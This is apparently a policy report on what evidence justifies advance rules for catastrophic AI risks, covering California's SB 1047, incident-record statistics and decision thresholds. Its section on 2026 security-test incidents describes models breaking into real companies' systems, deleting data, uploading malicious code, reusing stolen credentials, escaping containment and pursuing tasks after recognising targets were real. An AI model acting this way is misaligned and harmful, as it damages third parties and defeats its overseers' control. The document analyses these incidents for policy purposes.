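# What evidence should justify rules for AI risks that have not yet caused harm

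## Rules made before any harm, and the dispute over their evidence

An ex ante rule is a legal duty or limit that applies before any harm occurs. Under a building code, for example, a builder has to meet standards for exits and load-bearing walls before anyone moves in, whether or not a building of that design has ever collapsed. Under liability, by contrast, people may act as they choose, and a court makes them pay if someone gets hurt. Smokers and US states, for instance, sued cigarette makers over illnesses that smoking had already caused.

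Most fields of law mix the two, and governments now have to choose a mix for some AI risks that have no record of harm. One such risk is that somebody uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. "No record of harm" applies only to outcomes on that scale. Criminals already use AI for fraud and fake intimate images. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

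### The costs of waiting and of acting early

Under liability, a court rules after an injury, so it does not have to guess whether the hazard exists, and nobody pays for precautions against a danger that never arises. The prospect of damages also gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, and the company usually knows its product better than a legislator does. Liability is probably enough for many ordinary product defects.

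It works much less well when nobody can undo the harm. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. A developer who learns six months later that the model gives novices real help with pathogens can pay compensation but cannot withdraw the model.

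Liability can also deter too little when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells a product with a one in a thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's expected bill is only $2 million. If it considers only that bill, it will refuse to spend $3 million on a precaution that would remove the whole risk. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring the company to buy insurance before releasing the product, but that requirement is itself an ex ante rule.

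Speed is also a problem, because a legislature needs months or years to write a law. If a new model suddenly makes attackers much more capable, the harm could come after the first clear warning but before the first statute. The law lagged even on tobacco, which harmed people slowly, over decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the suppression of independent research on smoking weakened state efforts to protect consumers and led to expensive litigation that better information could have avoided. Establishing liability also requires evidence, which the defendant may hold.

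Acting early also has drawbacks. If the hazard turns out not to be real, companies have spent money on compliance for nothing, and the public has gone without any products the rule delayed. Even when the hazard is real, a rule can be bad because its drafters did not yet understand what they were regulating. Bommasani and colleagues draw from the history of the internet the lesson that early choices about design and governance persist long after their problems become obvious. They use this to argue for building safety in early, but it is also a reason to avoid hasty rules, which tend to persist because firms build compliance departments around them and whoever benefits from them defends them.

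### California's Senate Bill 1047

In 2024 California nearly adopted an ex ante rule for catastrophic AI risk. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to a later California State Assembly committee analysis, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training began. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking the work. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Gluck (2024) notes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it would have made developers liable, in some form, for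 "critical harms".

The bill's backers defined its target as the creation of weapons of mass destruction, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or crimes that an AI system carries out autonomously. Their explanatory page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, acknowledges that these are "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess" and adds that models trained in the next couple of years might have them. The case for the bill therefore rested on a forecast rather than on past harm.

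Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, attacked SB 1047 on this ground in a letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties or weapons created with advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren also objected that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not exist yet, and that without standardised tests a developer could not confirm with confidence that a model was able to cause a critical harm. As an example of a drawback of caution, Lofgren cited Meta's decision to withhold its advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) from Europe because of the rules there.

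On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California made the argument to Governor Gavin Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy" and that the bill leaned toward "hypothetical existential risks". The legislature then amended the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the State Assembly that there was still no evidence to justify "such a restrictive law at this time". For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical materials and tools an attacker would need.

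In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) described severe risks from the next generation of AI if developers built it without enough care, and called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that the bill was light, with no licensing regime and no requirement to get a government agency's permission before training a model. Both chambers passed it easily.

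Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. But a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and the bill, in Newsom's view, lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Despite the veto message's reputation as a demand for proof, this is a request for evidence about where the technology is heading, which a government can in principle have before anyone gets hurt. Newsom's other main objection was that a threshold set by cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". This is an example of the worry about early rules, since a rule based on a dollar figure chosen in 2024 could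 end up covering the wrong models.

Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying in a California State Senate press release that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. That reply is weak on its own, because the drafters' standing doesn't show how strong the evidence for the bill is.

The governor then turned to outside experts, who published the *California Report* in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but they counted modelling, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence, along with observed harms. They argue that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. The example is sound, but it is an easy case, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, while the same report describes the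 science of testing AI models as immature.

### The evidence dilemma

California faced what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Independent experts write the report with advisers nominated by some 30 governments. Its first edition (Bengio, 2025) said that measures governments take on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leap suddenly.

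The second edition, from February 2026, keeps the term but describes both dangers differently. Bengio and colleagues now warn that acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions" or, in the introduction, adopting ones that are "ineffective or even harmful". They no longer describe early interventions as possibly "unnecessary". They warn that waiting can leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts", but the passage no longer mentions mitigation becoming impossible. These changes are small and may not mean much, but the emphasis does shift. The worry about early action no longer includes the possibility that the hazard doesn't exist, and is now about bad rules, which are possible whether or not it exists.

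The 2026 edition also explains which risks the dilemma affects most. AI capabilities change quickly, and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. There is now robust empirical evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, while for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Both editions disclaim policy recommendations, but the first mentions two arrangements that might make the choice easier. In the first arrangement, a company or government prepares a measure in advance, and new evidence of a risk triggers it. In the second, a developer has to supply evidence of safety before it releases a model, so missing evidence delays the release instead of the rule.

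### Three questions in one dispute

"There is not enough evidence" can mean several things, and people meant most of them in the fight over SB 1047. The claim can be about whether the hazard is real, that is, how probable it is that some model, now or soon, could give decisive help to a mass killing. It can also be about how sure a government must be before it acts, or about which rule is justified, since a duty to publish a safety plan and a ban on release do not need the same support.

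People can agree on how likely a hazard is and still disagree about whether to regulate it. Two legislators could both believe there is a 2% chance that models of the next few years will make such an attack feasible. One votes for the bill because she thinks 2% is far too high for a risk of that size, and the other votes against it because he thinks 2% does not justify slowing down an industry. They disagree about the evidence threshold, the probability of a real hazard above which a particular rule is justified. Further research on the hazard might never resolve their disagreement unless it changed the 2% estimate a lot. The precautionary principle, the idea that lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify delaying protection, bears on where to set the threshold but not on how likely the hazard is.

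Lofgren was right that there was "little scientific evidence of harm", and the bill's own backers had conceded as much. But evidence of harm is different from evidence of a hazard, and a lack of harm so far settles the matter only for someone who already believes that a government must see casualties before it acts. Lofgren does not seem to have held that view about every kind of rule. In the letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo backed the bill's protections for whistleblowers and welcomed its new public reporting requirements as a way to learn about the "true risks" of advanced systems. They cited the lack of evidence against the bill's core restrictions, but not against these lighter duties. Newsom accepted that the threat was serious enough to act on but rejected the bill's approach, without saying how much evidence a better bill would need.

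*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) places both politicians in a wider movement for "evidence-based AI policy" and warns that too strict a standard can keep governments from gathering the evidence they lack. Hardly anyone on either side of these exchanges named a standard specific enough to judge whether a given body of evidence met it.

Trade law already contains such standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on trade between its member governments. One of them, the SPS Agreement ("sanitary and phytosanitary"), covers measures to protect food safety and animal and plant health, such as a ban on certain meat or a quarantine on imported apples. Since 1995 it has required these measures to be based on science, partly to stop governments from presenting protection of their own farmers as protection of health. An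 exporting country that thinks a measure fails this test can bring a case before a panel, usually of three people, which often consults scientists and issues a written ruling. Either side could appeal on points of law to the WTO's standing Appellate Body until December 2019, when it became unable to hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Panels and the Appellate Body have issued many reasoned decisions on when scientific evidence is enough to justify protection, including in cases where the feared harm had not occurred in the importing country. The treaty also deals separately with matters that the Californians argued about all at once: the assessment of the risk, the level of protection a government wants, and whether the measure restricts trade more than that level requires. The treaty does not govern AI, and WTO rulings under it do not bind anyone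 who writes rules for AI models, but this report uses them as an example of how judges have reasoned about thin evidence.

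## What an empty incident record does and does not show

Lofgren's objection to SB 1047, that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties, was a claim about an incident record. An incident record is the known cases in which a hazard has caused harm and the exposure over which people counted them, such as a number of flights, operations or conversations with a model. A full claim of "no incident history" would be that a particular kind of harm did not occur over a stated exposure, while a reporting system that would have caught it was running. People usually leave out most of these conditions, and the claim fails if any one of them is not met.

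### Kind of harm, exposure and detection

The kind of harm that an incident record counts is easy to redefine. Richard Feynman, a physicist, served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that broke right through, and Feynman wrote that "with this definition no engine has yet failed".

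AI incident records have the same problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated entries. In August 2026 it had two entries for what appears to be the same break-in by a Meta model during a security test. According to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the event as harm to property because the model altered another company's systems.

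People overestimate exposure when they count occasions on which the harm could not have happened. For example, a biological attack with a model's help requires a person who wants to carry it out and a model good enough to help, so a billion conversations about recipes and spreadsheets add almost nothing to the exposure for that harm.

Detection is probably the weakest part for AI. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, beginning in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist quoted in Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" such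 behaviour. Developers may also not disclose what they do detect. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

Undetected incidents can mislead even careful reviewers. In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. METR's statement was still true, since it concerned public use of the finished model, but neither METR nor Anthropic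 knew about the January incident when they assessed the risk.

### Twenty-four flights without a loss

If an empty incident record rests on a clear definition of harm and a correct count, and nothing was missed, we can calculate how large a risk it rules out. If each trial independently has the same probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of $n$ trials in a row with no harm is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ so large that a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives an upper 95% bound on the rate of roughly $p = 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

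*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to doctors who read reports of surgery without complications, for samples of more than 30. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%.

Before Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a vehicle. That record was compatible with a shuttle that failed on up to about 12% of its flights (12.5% by the shortcut, 11.7% by the exact formula). Casper and colleagues use the same example but count only the Challenger vehicle's own nine earlier launches, which raises the exact bound to 28%. Which count is right depends on how alike the shuttles were, which engineers would have to judge.

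The estimates Feynman collected differed by a factor of a thousand. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. As Feynman pointed out, the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The disagreement also extended to the main engines alone:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure from the main engines |
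|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Twenty-four successful flights did little to settle whether the engineers or the managers were right about the shuttle's risk. If the engineers were right about the shuttle as a whole, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not, was therefore about 0.79. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible should still have given the engineers a 44% chance of being right after the 24th landing. Bringing the upper bound on the risk of a loss down to the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000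 flights without one. The loss of Challenger, by contrast, was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The 12% is an upper limit, however, and a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using the upper bound to be conservative may backfire when the number is used in a later decision. It also points out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting estimates. An analyst who began by treating every shuttle failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate 3.8% per flight after 24 successes. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, gives 2%. The paper advises using everything else one knows about the hazard, which for a short record will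 usually matter more than the record does.

### Why the bound hardly applies to AI

The formula assumes that every trial carries the same risk. That was roughly true of the shuttle, which NASA modified between flights but did not redesign. AI developers replace their models every few months with ones meant to do things the previous models couldn't. If no earlier model could give a novice decisive help with a pathogen, then years of harmless use of those models are no evidence about the first model that can.

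In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic measured how much risk can change from one model to another, using a simulated security exercise based on one of its incidents. Models could succeed only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models were safer in this exercise, but where the danger comes from capability itself, as with help in making weapons, the next model could easily be more dangerous.

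Anthropic's figures also show that an incident rate depends on how often models face situations that could lead to harm. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of those runs probably never put a model in a situation like the simulated one, where Mythos 5 did serious harm most of the time, so the low rate does not show that harm would be rare in such situations.

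Counting years instead of runs does not give a much more useful bound. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI-assisted attack has caused mass casualties since. If each year counts as one trial, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk of such an attack is 53% a year. Hardly anybody thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from outside the incident record.

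An empty record can be useful evidence. METR was reasoning about one model that stayed the same while many people used it, so a few weeks without incidents were some evidence about the weeks to come. An empty record is also strong evidence against a prediction of frequent harm. If a forecaster expected ten independent AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 22,000, so a single such year would nearly refute the forecast. If the forecaster expected one attack a century, the chance of a year with none would be 99%, and that year would be almost no evidence against the forecast. The dispute over catastrophic AI risk is mostly about rare hazards of this kind.

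### Evidence that does not need a disaster

Feynman had evidence besides the number of flights. People who write rules for AI can also look beyond the incident record, to known mechanisms, similar technologies, simulations and near misses.

Bommasani and colleagues give the nuclear weapon as an example of a harm that people could predict from a known mechanism, and the history of the first bombs supports them. The United States never ran a full test of the uranium bomb design it used on Hiroshima, because physicists understood the chain reaction and trusted the simple mechanism that set it off. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, which had to squeeze a metal core evenly from all sides, so they tested one in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. Even with settled physics, they relied on theory alone only when they understood every step of the design.

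For AI, people understand some steps this well and not others. Pathogens can certainly kill millions of people. It is much less clear how much a model adds to what a novice could already do with a search engine and a library (its marginal risk), or whether the novice could then do the laboratory work. Nobody can calculate the answers from theory, so researchers have to test particular models. There is even less theory about loss of control. When Anthropic searched its training process for the source of the bad reasoning in Mythos 5's incident, it could not identify a single root cause, and its checks before release had not warned of a problem that severe.

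In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. They did not claim that the evidence about AI was as strong as the physics of the nuclear bomb. They reported that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought that harm to whole societies could come within months.

Comparison with similar technologies worked well for estimating the shuttle's risk. NASA's range safety officer looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate somewhat below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. Even at 1 in 1,000 per rocket, the risk would have been 200 times the managers'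 figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Solid-fuel rockets resemble one another more closely than anything resembles a new AI model. Earlier models are the obvious comparison, but they differ in capability, which is what worries people. An analyst could also use ordinary software or laboratory accidents, and each comparison would give a different estimate of the risk.

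A simulation's results are only as good as its assumptions. Hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's rockets, and NASA used a mathematical model to predict how deep the erosion would go. Feynman found that the model was based on "empirical curve fitting" instead of physical understanding, and that actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted. In simulations of AI behaviour, the AI model may also be able to tell that the situation is artificial. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what those results mean for the real world.

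In a near miss, some of the events that lead to serious harm occur, but the harm does not. Near misses are useful evidence because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose a machine kills somebody only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails once in ten uses. A death will occur about once in a thousand uses, so 24 uses will probably pass without one. But in those 24 uses each safeguard will fail about two or three times, and an engineer who records these failures can estimate the danger long before anybody dies. The estimate will be too low if one cause, such as cold weather, can make all three safeguards fail at once.

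People can also mistake near misses for evidence of safety. On one shuttle flight before the Challenger disaster, an O-ring eroded through a third of its radius. A test had shown that the ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The beam was designed not to crack at all, so the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something, and nobody knows how deep the next one will go. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, so each flight that landed safely with eroded rings should have raised NASA's estimate of the danger. Instead, NASA took those flights as evidence of safety and launched Challenger, which broke apart after one of the joints sealed by O-rings failed.

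### The break-ins during security tests in 2026

AI developers had a series of such events in 2026. Anthropic's cases all began with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

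Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and attacked it in four runs. It entered a database of real user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public store from which programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran the code within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

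Meta confirmed a similar break-in in August. Its statement, reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw at another company. Google confirmed similar break-ins in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular had again run the test, and a fictional company had again shared a real one's name. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time it identified the company as real.

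The developers drew different conclusions from broadly similar events. Meta called its case an inadvertent error and promised a full account later. Google called its cases "mistaken identity". Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays press reports, says Google had not disclosed them because it did not regard them as misalignment, meaning a fault in what the model was disposed to do. The public record of these incidents therefore depended partly on a company's judgement about its own model. Such judgements can change quickly. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and kept pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

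Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake about whether the systems were real. A separate case also suggests that the model was not simply mistaken. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it, and in that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

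Counting all these events as independent would still be a mistake. Irregular told Axios that the same security issues were behind the Google incidents and those at other developers. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these incidents with the OpenAI case, in which an agent found and used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet by itself.

Some AI risks that once had no incident record now have one. AI models have entered outsiders' computer systems without permission, taken data and deleted records, and at least one model did so after recognising that its target was real. There have also been failures to contain a model during testing. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) demands federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties before "a more consequential incident" occurs. The evidence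 supports those particular demands well because they concern the safeguards that failed.

No large-scale loss of control has been recorded, though the incidents are near misses for its early stages. A model acted outside its permitted area and harmed strangers, and nobody noticed for weeks or months. For control to be lost, a model would also have to keep operating when people tried to stop it. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that a model given a task may pursue it at other people's expense, but weak evidence about whether a model would resist its developer.

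Biological misuse remains entirely among the risks that have not yet caused harm. It would start with a person who wanted to kill, and that person would need a model that is useful in a laboratory rather than on a network. The incidents also reveal little about the safeguards against such a person, because Anthropic had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic reports that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main break-ins, but those filters are designed to detect cyberattacks, so their success would not show that a filter for biology works.

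## How the costs of error set the evidence threshold

The strength of evidence a government needs before adopting a rule against a hazard depends on the consequences of being wrong. The government can err by imposing a rule against a hazard that is not real (a false alarm) or by failing to impose one against a real hazard (a miss).

### A threshold from two mistakes

Suppose a rule costs $100 million whether or not the hazard is real, and prevents a $10 billion loss if it is.

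| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the rule | Costs 1 | Costs 1 (false alarm) |
| Government does nothing | Costs 100 (missed hazard) | Costs 0 |

If the hazard is not real, adopting the rule costs 1 more than doing nothing. If it is real, doing nothing costs 99 more than adopting the rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real. The rule then lowers the expected cost whenever $99p > 1-p$, which means whenever $p$ is above 1%. More generally, if a false alarm costs $F$ more than correctly doing nothing, and a missed hazard costs $M$ more than correctly adopting the rule, the evidence threshold is

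$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a rule costs the same whether or not the risk is real, the threshold is its cost divided by the loss it prevents. A rule that costs 1 and prevents only half of a loss of 100 therefore has a threshold of 2%.

The two legislators in the earlier example both put the probability at 2% but voted differently. Under this formula, she should vote for the bill if she thinks it prevents a loss of more than 50 times its cost, and he should vote against it if he thinks it prevents less. An economist who measured the cost of compliance might do more to settle their dispute than a biologist who studied the hazard.

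How strong new evidence must be to move the probability across the threshold depends on the initial probability. Suppose that experts initially put the probability of the hazard at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. A threshold of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 999/99, or about 10, to reach it. If the experts had started at 0.01%, the ratio would have to be about 100. If they had started at 2%, the rule would already be worth adopting, and the government should drop it only if new evidence pointed against the hazard by about 2 to 1. For comparison, the 24 safe shuttle flights had a likelihood ratio of 0.79, and the loss of Challenger had one of 1,000.

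This calculation treats a loss of 100 as exactly 100 times as bad as a loss of 1, but most people would probably consider it worse than that. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of choosing between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people would pay the $20. A government that shared their attitude would set its threshold somewhat below 1%.

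### Acting on an imperfect test

Regulators usually get a test result rather than the likelihood ratio itself, and have to decide how bad the result must be before they act. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models this decision with signal detection theory. The theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator has to judge whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise.

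In the model, a regulator tests a technology and gets a score. Harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones, but both sets of scores vary, so some harmless technologies score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator picks a cutoff and imposes the rule on anything that scores above it. A higher cutoff means fewer false alarms and more missed hazards.

The test's discriminability, $d'$, measures how well it distinguishes harmful technologies from harmless ones. It is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. At $d'=0$ the test is no better than a coin toss. Given one harmful and one harmless technology, a test with $d'=1$ ranks them correctly 76% of the time, and a test with $d'=3$ 98% of the time.

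The best cutoff, $x^*$, is the score at which the likelihood ratio $\ell$ satisfies

$$\ell(x^*) = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} \times \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{C_{FN}-C_{TP}}$$

The first fraction is the odds against the hazard before the test. In the second, the top line is the extra cost of a false alarm (a false positive rather than a true negative) and the bottom line is the extra cost of a missed hazard (a false negative rather than a true positive). With the numbers above, this comes to 999 × 1/99, or about 10, the same ratio as before. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless technologies score 0 on average, the best cutoff is

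$$x^* = \frac{\ln \ell(x^*)}{d'} + \frac{d'}{2}$$

The table shows how well a regulator using the best cutoff would do with each of three tests when a missed hazard costs 100 and when it costs 10,000. The rule still costs 1, and the initial probability is still 0.1%.

| Discriminability | Loss of 100: hazards caught | Loss of 100: false alarms | Loss of 10,000: hazards caught | Loss of 10,000: false alarms |
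|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'=1$ | 3.5% | 0.25% | 99.7% | 96% |
| $d'=2$ | 44% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 56% |
| $d'=3$ | 77% | 1.2% | 98.8% | 23% |

With a loss of 100 and the weakest test, the regulator should let through more than 96% of real hazards. A lower cutoff would catch more of them, but harmful technologies are so rare here that most of the additional alarms would be false, and the losses from those alarms would exceed the losses prevented by the additional catches. Using this test reduces the expected loss per technology by only 1%, from 0.1 to 0.099, while the test with $d'=3$ reduces it by 64%.

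A good result on a weak test also provides little reassurance. If a technology scores below the cutoff on a test with $d'=1$, the probability that it is harmful falls from 0.1% to 0.097%. On a test with $d'=3$, it falls to 0.024%. A developer's report that a model passed a test is therefore very little evidence of safety unless we know how often a dangerous model would fail that test.

With a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%, so the rule is worth adopting before anybody runs a test. Using the same weak test, the regulator now imposes the rule on 96% of harmless technologies. A better test is valuable here too, but for the opposite reason. It lets the regulator exempt most harmless technologies.

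Kaivanto divides cases into three regions. In the red-light region, the best cutoff is so low that practically any test score would trigger the rule, so the government should adopt the rule without waiting for a test. In the green-light region, the cutoff is so high that practically no score would trigger the rule, so the government should let the technology go ahead. The amber "wait-and-monitor" region lies between them, and there the decision should depend on the test result. The boundaries depend on how high a chance of a surprising result the regulator will tolerate.

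Weaker tests shrink the amber region. At $d'=0.5$ and a loss of 100, the best cutoff catches about six real hazards in a million, which is a green light. If the loss is 10,000, the same test gives a red light. So the lack of a good test does not by itself favour either side. Lofgren objected that SB 1047 relied on tests that did not exist yet. That was a fair criticism of a bill that required developers to assess their models with them, but not a reason to think no rule was justified. Without good tests, the decision depends on the initial probability and the costs, and Lofgren and the bill's supporters disagreed about both.

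Kaivanto uses the model to explain why people talk about precaution. Scientists conventionally accept a finding if they would see a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. In the example, this puts the cutoff at 1.64 whatever the stakes. At $d'=1$, the best cutoff is 2.81 when the loss is 100 and −1.80 when it is 10,000, so the scientific convention is too lenient for the smaller loss and far too strict for the larger one. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a "patch" for this mismatch that would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and governments weighed them against costs.

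The model could also explain why debates about technology polarise. For people who do not trust the scientists, $d'$ is effectively zero, so no study can change their minds. They will want a ban if they think the expected cost of a missed hazard is larger than that of a false alarm, and no restrictions if they think it is smaller.

### Sandboxes and foundation models

One way to stay in the amber region is to use a regulatory sandbox. A firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and with a limited number of customers. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and its medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. The limit on scale caps the damage if the product is harmful, and the trial helps the regulator tell harmful products from harmless ones.

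Kaivanto thinks this works for specific applications but not for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A regulator can list what might go wrong with software that reads X-rays and estimate what each error would cost. Nobody can estimate the costs of error for a foundation model, because nobody can list everything people might do with it. Foundation models also spread easily across borders, because people can run them on their own computers.

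The point about scale seems right, at least for models with downloadable weights, because a release can't serve as a trial if nobody can end it. The point about costs proves less than Kaivanto suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaivanto argues that the costs of error always depend on the particular rule, and that nobody can decide whether precaution is warranted without specifying the precaution. A government considering a requirement to filter questions about pathogens needs to know how much harm the filter would prevent and what burdens it would impose, including the legitimate research it would obstruct. Those estimates are hard to make, but they are finite in number and don't require knowing every use of the model.

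### Precautionary principles and their rival

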